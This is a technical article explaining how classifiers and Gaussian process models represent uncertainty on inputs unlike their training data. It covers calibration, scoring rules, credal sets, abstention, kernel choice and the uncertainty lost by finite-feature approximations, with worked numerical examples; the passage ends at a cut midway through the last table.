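# How learned models represent ignorance about inputs they have not observed

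## What it means to be rightly unsure about an input never seen

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It returns an output for any input of the right format, even one that resembles none of the examples. An image classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and trucks will still divide its probability among those three classes when given a photograph of a teapot. A robot that maps a corridor as it drives has a similar problem at a closed door, because its map has an entry for the space behind the door, which no sensor has reached. In both cases the system should output some form of "unknown". Statisticians and engineers have several ways to produce such an output, and they disagree about what form it should take.

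The space behind the door is either occupied or free, and opening the door will show which, but the teapot has no correct label on the classifier's list.

### Basic terms

The training support is the region of input space from which the training data came. An out-of-distribution input lies outside that region, or in a part of it where training data are very rare. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a weather-service chatbot, for which every utterance unrelated to the weather is out-of-distribution. The border is not always sharp. For example, ordinary photographs lie outside the training support of a handwritten-digit classifier, but some of them contain digits.

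For each input, a probabilistic model outputs a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Many models also have a prior, a distribution that expresses what the model assumes before it sees data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D for the training data, the prediction for an input x averages over all the parameter settings that the data leave open:

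p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

When the data provide little information about an input, the prediction depends mostly on the prior. A Gaussian process's predictions return to its prior far from the data, and many robot maps start with a prior probability of 0.5 that each location is occupied.

A probability of 0.5 can express two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Epistemic uncertainty, like that about the word, comes from a lack of data or knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data one collects.

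*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) splits the variance of a prediction into the average variance within each parameter setting (aleatoric) and the variance of the mean prediction across settings (epistemic). Suppose an outcome is coded 0 or 1 and two parameter settings are equally probable. The averaged prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25 whether both settings give a probability of 0.5 or one gives 0 and the other gives 1. The variance is all aleatoric in the first case and all epistemic in the second. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to several doctors who each decline to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory ones.

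The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model as well as on the world. A die roll is random for a model that ignores the physics of the throw, but would be predictable for one that tracked every relevant detail. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore treats the split as a modelling convention. The split is still useful in practice for inputs outside the training support, because what matters there is whether a further measurement would help.

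### Calibration and the inputs it refers to

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. A calibrated classifier is correct on 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. A single confident mistake is therefore little evidence that a model is miscalibrated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a test photograph that a neural network wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14%, but a perfectly calibrated network would also be wrong on about one in six of the images to which it gave that probability.

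The phrase "among all the inputs" assumes a population to count over, which formal treatments make explicit. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), for example, defines a predictor as calibrated "with respect to a distribution". Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on each of 1,000 familiar images and gets 800 right, so it is calibrated on them. On another 1,000 unfamiliar images, its confidence is also 0.8, but it gets only 100 right. Its accuracy across all 2,000 images is 45%. Whether the same model counts as calibrated therefore depends on which images the evaluator includes.

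Training data alone therefore cannot show that a model is calibrated on inputs outside the data's support. Two worlds could agree on every input inside the support and disagree on every input outside it. Both would produce the same training data, and hence the same model, but the model's forecasts for the outside inputs could match the frequencies in one world and miss them badly in the other. More data from inside the support would not help, and Liu and colleagues make this point for an infinite amount of it.

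Statisticians can sometimes carry a guarantee over to a new population by reweighting the old examples so that cases common in the new population count for more. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists the conditions for this when the mix of inputs changes: the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover every region where the new inputs fall, since a region with no examples has nothing to reweight. The same restriction affects methods guaranteed to include the right answer at a stated rate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) shows that this guarantee weakens when the test data differ from the calibration data.

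*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested temperature scaling on satellite imagery. This common method for correcting a network's confidence divides its raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. A constant fitted on clean images worked for clean images, but on images with heavy added cloud, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The constant could hardly have done better, because the clean images contained no information about clouds.

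Averages can also hide errors of opposite sign. Heiss and colleagues describe classifiers that pass a calibration check over a whole validation set despite being underconfident where data are dense and overconfident where data are scarce. Rescaling every output by one constant doesn't change how inputs rank by uncertainty, so it cannot lower uncertainty where data are dense while raising it where data are scarce.

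Calibration is also a weak goal because an uninformative forecast can satisfy it. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Statisticians penalise such forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) writes this as s(F, F) ≤ s(P, F) for a true distribution F and any forecast P. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum.

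The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for the answer that occurred, 0 for the others). The forecaster who always announces 30% has an average score of 0.42, while one who correctly foresees every wet and dry day scores 0. Both are calibrated, but the score distinguishes them. However, the score is also an average over a population of inputs, so without labels from outside the support it cannot measure performance there.

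### Three answers for an unseen input

If the data cannot determine the right forecast, something else has to. The literature offers three main candidates.

The uniform distribution gives each of K possible answers a probability of 1/K. Using it means assuming that these are the right answers to consider and that nothing favours one over another.

A model that uses the base rate gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If a tenth of the locations in the corridor were occupied, the robot would assign a 0.1 probability of being occupied to each location behind the door. This assumes that the unseen region has the same mix of answers as the seen one, which is plausible for another room in the same building but much less so for a lift shaft. Neural networks sometimes move towards the base rate without being explicitly designed to. *Deep Neural Networks Tend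 To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that, as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often approach the best constant prediction, which is the best a model can do without seeing the input.

The last candidate replaces the single distribution with either a set of probabilities or an explicit "unknown". The reason is easiest to see from a defect in the uniform answer, whose probabilities change when someone lists the possible outcomes differently.

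*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) uses the standard example from John Maynard Keynes, in which a man is known only to come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three countries equally gives France a probability of 1/3. If Ireland and Great Britain are merged into "British Isles", equal treatment gives France 1/2, although the evidence about the man is the same. The classifier of cats, dogs and trucks has the same problem. A uniform forecast over its three labels gives "animal" a probability of 2/3, while a uniform forecast over "animal" and "truck" gives it 1/2. Splitting "dog" into a hundred breeds would make "truck" very improbable, again without new evidence.

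For numerical outputs, assigning equal probabilities also gives different answers depending on how the quantity is expressed. In a problem from Richard von Mises that Norton retells, a glass holds water and wine, with a ratio of water to wine somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If every value of that ratio is equally probable, the chance that the glass holds at least as much water as wine is 2/3. Applying the same rule to the ratio of wine to water, which lies in the same range, makes that chance 1/3.

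One response to such examples is that some lists are better than others. Norton cites a proposal by the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman to choose the level of detail by scientific judgment. Engineers can often do this, because the purpose of the system determines which distinctions matter. Norton objects that a person may be too ignorant to know which description to prefer. He concludes that complete ignorance is a state in which every uncertain proposition, and every uncertain part of it, has the same degree of belief. No probability distribution can represent this state, because the probability of "British Isles" must equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

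A set of distributions comes closer to representing ignorance than a single distribution does. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the credal set, which contains the distributions that remain possible given what one knows. For a coin known to be fair, the set has one member, with a probability of 0.5 for heads. For the meaning of "kichwa", the probability of "head" may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A single uniform distribution cannot represent this difference. With the widest possible set, Keynes's merger also makes no difference to the range for France, which is still 0 to 1. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lists credal predictors that other researchers have built from ensembles of networks and from Bayesian neural networks.

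A credal set does not by itself determine an action. If a robot's map gives the space behind the door a probability of being occupied anywhere from 0 to 1, the robot still needs a rule for whether to drive there. A rule that always plans for the worst member of the set will treat all unseen space as a wall.

An explicit "unknown" avoids this by making the refusal itself an action, with its own cost. In the model that Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, adopt, a classifier may abstain on any input for a fixed penalty α, which is smaller than the penalty of 1 for an error. The penalty might represent the time of a doctor who reads the scan instead. Kalai and Kanade consider blind spots, regions that the test data reach and the training data do not. Lung scans with signs of COVID-19, for instance, could not appear in a training set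 from before 2019. No learner can guarantee accuracy in an arbitrary blind spot. A learner that may abstain can nevertheless limit its expected loss to

α · |P − Q| + (2d log₂ 3n) / n

where |P − Q| measures how little the training distribution P and the test distribution Q overlap (0 if they are identical, 1 if they are disjoint), d measures the complexity of the family of candidate classifiers, and n is the number of training examples and also of test examples. If 10% of the test inputs fall in blind spots and training otherwise matches testing, an abstention penalty of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the bound. The second term shrinks as n grows.

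The algorithm chooses where to abstain by minimising the worst loss that any candidate consistent with the training labels could cause. This works better than abstaining wherever the training data leave the label open, a rule that can reject every test input even when the training and test distributions are the same. The guarantee requires that the true labelling function belong to the chosen family and that the learner have a batch of unlabelled test inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), whose earlier algorithm gave the first substantial guarantees of this type, proved that the unlabelled inputs are necessary.

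"Unknown" is the only answer that fits the teapot, because any division of probability among cat, dog and truck assumes that one of them is correct.

### The worst-case argument for the uniform forecast

Many systems cannot abstain and must output one distribution. Liu and colleagues give a reason to prefer the uniform distribution that does not assume the classes are equally frequent. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, conventionally called "nature". Inside the training support, nature must follow the pattern that produced the data. Outside it, nature may choose any label, including the one that gives the forecast the worst score. The forecaster tries to minimize its worst-case score.

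With two classes, a forecast that gives probability p to its favoured class has a Brier score of 2(1 − p)² if that class occurs and 2p² if the other one does.

| Probability of the favoured class | Score if right | Score if wrong | Share of correct guesses needed to beat 0.5 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 75% |

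Compared with a forecast of 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.48 when it is right and increases it by 1.12 when it is wrong. If an opponent can always make the forecast wrong, the penalty grows as the forecast moves further from 0.5.

The argument extends to K classes. The uniform forecast scores 1 − 1/K whichever class occurs. Any other forecast must give some class less than 1/K, and if that class occurs, the score exceeds 1 − 1/K. The uniform forecast is therefore the only one that minimizes the worst-case score. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of scoring rules that includes the logarithmic score. A general theorem in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) underlies the result. It shows that, under broad conditions, the distribution with the greatest entropy (the most spread-out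 one that the known facts permit) also leads to the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Outside the support, the only known fact is that the probabilities sum to 1, so the most spread-out distribution is the uniform one.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the forecast for any input should be a weighted mixture of the model's learned prediction and the uniform distribution, with the weight on the learned prediction equal to the probability that the input lies inside the support. Suppose a ten-class model gives "truck" a probability of 0.95, and the input has a probability of 0.2 of being inside the support. The mixture then gives "truck" a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. The recipe takes the weight as given, but finding it is the hardest part. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe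 the existing theory on whether a learner can detect inputs outside the support as highly pessimistic, although they show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning.

The worst-case argument still depends on the list of classes. The Brier score is computed over those classes, so merging cat and dog into one class changes the game and therefore the optimal forecast. The theorem also does not show that worst-case reasoning is wise. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on that question and warn that all such approaches have their own problems.

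The most serious objection to the uniform answer is that it assumes nature is adversarial, whereas real unseen inputs are often related to known ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is conservative for this reason, and because it treats confusing any two classes as a grave mistake, as when two cancers need entirely different treatments. Heiss and colleagues add that prior knowledge can justify confidence far from the data, for example where the modelled quantity is known to follow a straight line.

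Liu and colleagues' example of a related input is a pickup truck shown to a classifier whose ten classes include "truck" but not "pickup truck". If "truck" counts as the right answer, the uniform forecast scores 0.90, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 for "truck", with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, scores about 0.18 when "truck" is right and 1.29 when it is wrong. On average, it beats the uniform forecast if "truck" is right for more than 35% of such inputs.

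## How the kernel of a Gaussian process sets uncertainty away from the data

A classifier that gives "truck" extra probability for a pickup truck relies on a resemblance between inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) expresses such a resemblance as a number. It takes two inputs and returns the covariance of the unknown values at those inputs, which measures how strongly the values vary together. For the most common kernels, the covariance is large when the inputs are close and near zero when they are far apart.

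A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, fully specified by a mean function m(x) and a kernel k(x, x′). At any finite set of inputs, the function's values follow a joint Gaussian distribution with means given by m and covariances given by k. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023), design engineers have used Gaussian processes since the early 2000s as fast substitutes for slow simulations. Some robot maps and the output layers of some neural networks use the same mathematics.

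### The posterior formulas

Suppose the training data consist of n inputs with observed values y₁, …, yₙ, each equal to the true function value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior that is also a Gaussian process. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give its mean and variance at any input x, which in slightly simpler notation are

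mean(x) = m(x) + cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The vector c lists the covariances between x and the n training inputs. K is the n × n matrix of covariances among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each observation's variance. The vector y − m contains the differences between the observed values and their prior means.

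The posterior mean at an input x is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed values and their prior means. The weights use the inverse of the observations' covariance matrix to account for overlap, since two observations side by side provide little more information than one. The posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the part that the data explain. If x is so far from the data that its covariance with every observation is close to zero, both adjustments nearly disappear and the posterior is close to the prior.

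The posterior variance of the function at x is epistemic, because more observations near x would reduce it. The variance of a new noisy measurement also includes the noise variance σ², which is aleatoric. The computation needed to invert the covariance matrix of n observations grows with n³. Approximations with a finite number of features need less computation, but their variance can fail to rise away from the data.

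The most common kernel is the squared-exponential:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

Here r is the distance between the inputs, s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a single noise-free observation, y = 2, the posterior mean at distance r from the observation is 2 exp(−r²/2) and the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−r²).

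| Distance from the observation | Mean, ℓ = 1 | Variance, ℓ = 1 | Mean, ℓ = 3 | Variance, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 1.21 | 0.63 |

At distance 3, the model with length scale 1 has almost returned to its prior. The model with length scale 3 has the same mean and variance there as the first model has at distance 1. The predictions depend only on the ratio of distance to length scale, so a model with a longer length scale returns to its prior farther from the data. Duvenaud's *Kernel Cookbook* gives the rule of thumb that a squared-exponential model generally cannot extrapolate more than one length scale beyond its data.

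The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance, so the variance depends only on where the data lie, as long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed. If the observation had been 200 instead of 2, the mean at distance 1 would be 121 and the variance would still be 0.63, although a value of 200 is extremely improbable under a prior with a variance of 1. With two observations at distance 2 from each other and ℓ = 1, the variance halfway between them is 0.35 whether both values are 2 or one is 2 and the other is −2. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the model is correct, and warn that it can cause miscalibration when the model is wrong.

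### The return to the prior as an assumption

With ℓ = 1, the model's 95% interval at distance 9 runs from −1.96 to 1.96, a definite forecast that can be badly wrong. If the unknown quantity is the wear of a machine part, which starts at 2 and rises by 1 with every unit of distance, its true value at distance 9 is 11, far outside the interval. The error keeps growing after the model's variance levels off at the prior variance. Nemani and colleagues describe this saturation as a limit on the reliability of Gaussian processes, though they also point out that the method was originally meant for interpolation.

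The prior mean does not have to be zero. Duvenaud recommends fitting a constant mean to the data in most cases. Predictions far from the data then return to a typical observed value, the numerical counterpart of the base rate. An engineer who trusts a physical law can instead use its prediction as the mean function, so that the model's predictions return to the law's.

The interval is calibrated at any distance for functions drawn from the prior. If someone drew many such functions and kept those with a value of 2 at the observed input, 95% of them would fall inside the stated interval at distance 9. This guarantee does not cover how often the interval would be wrong in a world where parts wear out steadily.

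### Kernels that stay uncertain, or certain, at any distance

With some kernels, the variance never returns to a fixed prior value away from the data. The linear kernel, in its simplest form k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′, describes straight lines with an unknown height and slope. After an observation of 2 at x = 0, the height is certain but the slope is not. The mean is 2 everywhere and the variance is x², which keeps growing with distance from the observation.

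A second noise-free observation at any other input would determine the line and reduce the variance to zero everywhere. If the observations are noisy, the variance still grows with distance. For example, with observations at x = 0 and x = 1, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at x = 1, about 1.8 at x = 10 and about 7.4 at x = 20.

A periodic kernel describes functions that repeat exactly. For a prior variance of 1, Duvenaud's formula is

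k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(πr/p) / ℓ²)

where p is the period. At a distance of exactly one period the covariance is 1, as it is at a distance of a thousand periods. A model of daily temperature with this kernel and a single noise-free reading at noon would be certain about the temperature at noon three years later.

Few real patterns repeat exactly. Multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one gives a locally periodic kernel, which lets the pattern change slowly. The next table gives results for each kernel after one noise-free observation of 2 at x = 0. The periodic kernels have a period of 2 and a length scale of 1, and the squared-exponential factor in the last row has a length scale of 10.

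| Kernel | Variance at distance 1 | Variance at distance 3 | Variance at distance 10 | Mean at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear | 1 | 9 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Periodic | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Locally periodic | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

All four models have the same single observation. They differ at distance 10 because their kernels encode different assumptions about the function, and that observation is not enough to determine which assumption is right.

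### From latent values to class probabilities

A Gaussian process produces numbers of any size, whereas a classifier needs probabilities. A two-class Gaussian-process classifier therefore applies an S-shaped function S, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, to an unobserved function f. Because f is uncertain, the classifier averages over its posterior. *Gaussian Process Classifier* gives this average, with the logistic function as S, in a form equivalent to

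p(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ S(f) p(f | x, D) df

If S is instead the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the integral equals exactly Φ(μ / √(1 + v)), where μ is the mean of f at x and v is its variance. For μ = 2, the probability of the first class is 0.98 if the variance is 0, 0.73 if it is 10 and 0.58 if it is 100. When the variance is large, nearly half of the plausible values of f are strongly negative and give probabilities close to 0. Most of the rest give probabilities close to 1, so the average is near one half.

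With a squared-exponential kernel, the variance cannot exceed the prior variance, so the probability approaches one half far from the data mainly because μ returns to zero. If training fixed f at 2 for one input, the model in the first table with ℓ = 1 would give a probability of 0.98 at that input, 0.83 at distance 1 and 0.51 at distance 3.

A classifier can become more confident with distance from the data even though its latent variance grows without limit. Suppose the latent function f is a straight line through zero whose slope has a posterior mean of 2 and a variance of 1. At distance r from zero, f has a mean of 2r and a variance of r². The predicted probability of the positive class is then 0.92 at distance 1 and approaches 0.98 as r grows.

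A Gaussian process classifier can predict a probability of 0.5 either on a well-observed boundary between two classes or far from all data. The latent variance distinguishes these cases because it is almost zero on the boundary and equals the prior variance far from the data.

With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces S and converts a list of scores into probabilities. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks’ Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compared Gaussian process classifiers of this kind with ordinary neural networks. The Gaussian processes used kernels that describe randomly initialised networks in the limit of infinite width, so each had a direct counterpart among finite networks. The training set was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories. The paper measured average confidence on photographs of house numbers and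 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs belong to a hundred other categories.

| Model | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian process with the matching kernel | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Convolutional network | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian process with the matching kernel | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian processes were much less confident than the networks, but their predictions were still far from uniform, which would put every confidence at 0.10. Although house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, these kernels evidently gave them enough covariance with the training photographs for the models to assign higher probability to particular classes.

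### The variance as a worst-case error

The posterior variance can be interpreted with or without probability. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) sets out the Bayesian interpretation, in which the variance is an average-case error, the expected squared difference between the posterior mean and a function drawn from the posterior.

Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, and the limits of such sums. Each member has a norm, a number that measures its size and roughness. For a function a₁k(·, x₁) + … + aₙk(·, xₙ), the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j. If the prior mean is zero and the observations are noise-free, the posterior mean has the smallest norm of all the functions in the space that pass through the observations.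 In the example with y = 2, this function is 2k(·, 0), with a norm of 2.

Kanagawa and colleagues show that the posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest error that this interpolation can make at x for any function with a norm of at most 1. For a function f with a larger norm, the limit grows in proportion:

|f(x) − mean(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √variance(x)

If f has a norm of 3 in the example with ℓ = 1, the posterior mean can be wrong by at most 2.4 at distance 1 and by at most 3.0 at distance 3. The bound is weak at distance 3 because the observation barely constrains f there. A bump of height 1 centred there has a norm of only 1 and changes the value at the observed input by 0.01.

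This reading replaces a probability distribution with an upper limit on the norm, which is also unknown. The data supply only a lower limit of 2, since no function with a smaller norm can pass through the observation, so the upper limit has to come from outside the data.

The return to the prior mean is still an assumption. Every copy of the squared-exponential kernel fades to zero far from its centre, and so does every function in the space. The space therefore contains no rising straight line and no constant other than zero, so the bound does not apply to the steadily wearing machine part.

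The two readings also concern different functions. When the kernel's space has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has probability zero of belonging to that space, though under suitable conditions it belongs to a slightly larger one. For noisy data, the squared worst-case error instead equals the posterior variance plus the noise variance, with the norm taken in the space of a kernel that includes the noise.

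### Length scales fitted to too little data

A Gaussian process has calibrated intervals if the true function is a draw from its prior, but someone must choose that prior. Kanagawa and colleagues suggest using the observed values to select the kernel or its parameters. This can be done by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters under which the observed values are most probable, or by cross-validation, which chooses the parameters that best predict observations left out of the fit. With either method, the observed values affect the variance through the kernel.

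This works only if the data contain enough information about the parameters. A single observation gives no information about the length scale. An observed value of 2, for example, is equally probable with ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 3, although these length scales give variances of 0.9999 and 0.63 at distance 3 from the observation.

When data are few, choosing a Gaussian process's length scale by maximum likelihood can make the model far too certain or too uncertain away from the observations. Suppose there are two noise-free readings at distance 1 from each other, and the prior variance is fixed at 1. If both readings are 2, the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows to infinity, and the predictive variance falls to zero everywhere. If the readings are 2 and −2, the best length scale is zero, and the model is maximally uncertain everywhere except at the two observed inputs. More observations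 and a noise term reduce this problem, but the risk remains wherever data are few.

Cross-validation is also a weak test of the kernel for inputs outside the training support. The observations it leaves out come from inside the support, usually close to other observations. It therefore tests the kernel over distances about as large as the gaps in the training data and provides little evidence about longer distances.

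Instead of choosing one length scale, we can average over several. Suppose ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 3 are equally probable after the single observation of 2. At distance 3, the average of the two variances is 0.82. The two means, 0.02 and 1.21, also differ, which adds 0.35. The total variance is 1.17, larger than under either length scale and even larger than the prior variance. Nemani and colleagues describe choosing the single most probable parameter setting as the usual practice. They consider a full posterior over the parameters difficult to obtain and of little added value in most cases. That judgment is reasonable when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce, as in this example, using a single setting can leave out much of the uncertainty.

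The worst-case bound can also allow for an unknown length scale. Suppose a function has norm at most B at length scale ℓ, and the engineer uses a squared-exponential kernel with a shorter length scale ℓ′. Comparing the two kernels' frequency spectra shows that the function's norm at ℓ′ is at most B (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2), where d is the number of input dimensions. An engineer who knows only that ℓ lies between 1 and 3 can therefore use ℓ′ = 1 and multiply the usual bound by 3^(d/2).

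For a single input variable, this factor is 1.73. At distance 3 in the example, the bound on the error becomes 1.73B, compared with 0.80B for an engineer who knows that the length scale is 3. For 100 input variables, the factor is about 7 × 10²³ and the bound is useless. If the chosen length scale is too long, the bound is not guaranteed to hold, because the true function may lie outside the kernel's space.

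### Kernels with the wrong smoothness

The squared-exponential kernel assumes a very smooth function, with infinitely many derivatives, while the exponential kernel, exp(−r/h), assumes a continuous but jagged one. With two noise-free observations 0.5 apart and length scales ℓ and h both set to 1, the posterior standard deviation halfway between the observations is 0.04 under the squared-exponential kernel and 0.49 under the exponential one. If the true function is drawn from the exponential kernel's prior, the squared-exponential model's 95% interval contains the function's value at that midpoint only about 14% of the time, even though the model is interpolating between nearby observations.

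Extra data can make the overconfidence worse. Matérn kernels have an adjustable smoothness α. Setting α = 1/2 gives the exponential kernel, and letting α go to infinity gives the squared-exponential kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues bound the posterior variance by a quantity proportional to the gap between observations raised to the power 2α. Halving the gap halves this bound for α = 1/2 and divides it by 32 for α = 5/2. With a smoother kernel, the variance thus shrinks faster for observations at the same locations, whether or not the function is smooth. Interpolation may still converge to a function that is rougher than the kernel implies, but the standard deviation may no longer describe the error.

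A single jump or sharp corner can cause the opposite failure by forcing the fitted length scale to become very short. The model then cannot extrapolate even through regions where the function is smooth. Duvenaud suggests that the kernel is probably wrong if the fitted length scale keeps shrinking as more data arrive. Haußmann and colleagues class errors from a misspecified model as systematic, because more data from the same source do not remove them.

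The experiment by Adlam and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of fitting the kernel. They tried 250 parameter settings for each model and kept the one with the best likelihood on held-out photographs from the training distribution. On ordinary test photographs, the Gaussian process with the convolutional kernel had an expected calibration error of 0.031, against 0.283 for the matching network. Under heavy artificial fog, the Gaussian process's error more than quadrupled to 0.134, though it remained below the network's 0.420. The models classified only about 50 to 60% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so the results do not carry over directly to modern networks.

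### Inputs with many dimensions

Distance becomes a poor guide to unfamiliarity when inputs have many dimensions. If training inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the average squared distance between two of them is d/6. With a length scale of 1, the covariance at that distance is 0.92 in one dimension but only 0.0002 in 100 dimensions. The function values at most pairs of training inputs are then nearly uncorrelated, and the model returns to its prior even inside the region the training inputs cover.

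A length scale of 10 restores the covariance of 0.92 in 100 dimensions, but it also leaves some unfamiliar inputs with a high covariance with the training data. If one variable differs from its training values by 5, five times the width of the cube, the typical covariance falls only from 0.92 to 0.81. In the one-dimensional model, the same difference reduces the covariance to 0.000004.

Engineers can give each variable its own length scale, so that changes in an important variable affect the kernel more than changes in an irrelevant one. Nemani and colleagues note that the number of parameters then grows with the number of variables, and that fitting the parameters requires many more observations.

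The data may also contain no information about the length scale that matters for a prediction. Suppose a laboratory tests bearings only at 20 °C. Temperature never varies in the training data, so its length scale has no effect on the likelihood. The model's uncertainty about a bearing at 60 °C then depends entirely on a length scale set by a default or a prior. If the laboratory had varied the temperature slightly and found no effect, the fit would probably have selected a very long length scale, and the model's uncertainty at 60 °C would be low.

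Nemani and colleagues list several ways to reduce the number of dimensions or parameters. One projects the inputs onto a few combinations of the original variables. The model then gives the same prediction and variance for inputs that differ only in a discarded direction, however far apart they are.

An additive kernel assumes that the function is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable. Suppose an engineer measures a machine without noise at low speed and low temperature, at high speed and low temperature, and at low speed and high temperature. Under an additive kernel, the value at high speed and high temperature must equal the sum of the second and third measurements minus the first. The predictive variance there is therefore zero, even if that point is many length scales away from the other three. With an ordinary squared-exponential kernel, the prediction at that distance would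 return to the prior. The additive model is right if speed and temperature act independently, but the engineer cannot tell from these three measurements whether they do.

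## How kernel models with finitely many features lose that uncertainty

With the additive kernel, the uncertainty at an unmeasured combination of speed and temperature disappeared because of an assumption about the machine. Computational shortcuts can also remove uncertainty that a kernel would otherwise have kept.

Gaussian processes need approximations for large datasets because inverting the covariance matrix of n observations takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, put the practical limit at a few thousand training cases. Faster computers have raised that limit, but doubling the data still multiplies the computation time by eight.

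### From a kernel to a weighted sum

A common shortcut writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of m fixed functions, called features:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

The weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variances v₁, …, vₘ. The model is still a Gaussian process, with the kernel

k(x, x′) = v₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + vₘφₘ(x)φₘ(x′)

Applying Bayes' rule now only requires finding the distribution of m weights, which takes computation proportional to nm² when n is larger than m. For 100,000 observations and 500 features, nm² is 40,000 times smaller than n³.

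The prior variance at x is k(x, x), the sum of the terms vⱼφⱼ(x)². Suppose the only feature is the bump exp(−x²/2), and its weight has a prior variance of 1. The variance of the function is then exp(−x²), which is 1 at the centre of the bump and about 0.0001 at x = 3. The prior therefore puts almost all its probability on function values close to zero at x = 3. Observations cannot correct this, because they never increase the variance in a model of this type.

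A noise-free observation of 2 at x = 0 forces the weight to be exactly 2. The posterior mean is then 2 exp(−x²/2), the same as for the exact process with a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 and a prior variance of 1, but the variances are very different.

| Distance from the observation | Mean, both models | One bump, variance before the observation | One bump, variance after | Exact process, variance after |
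|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |
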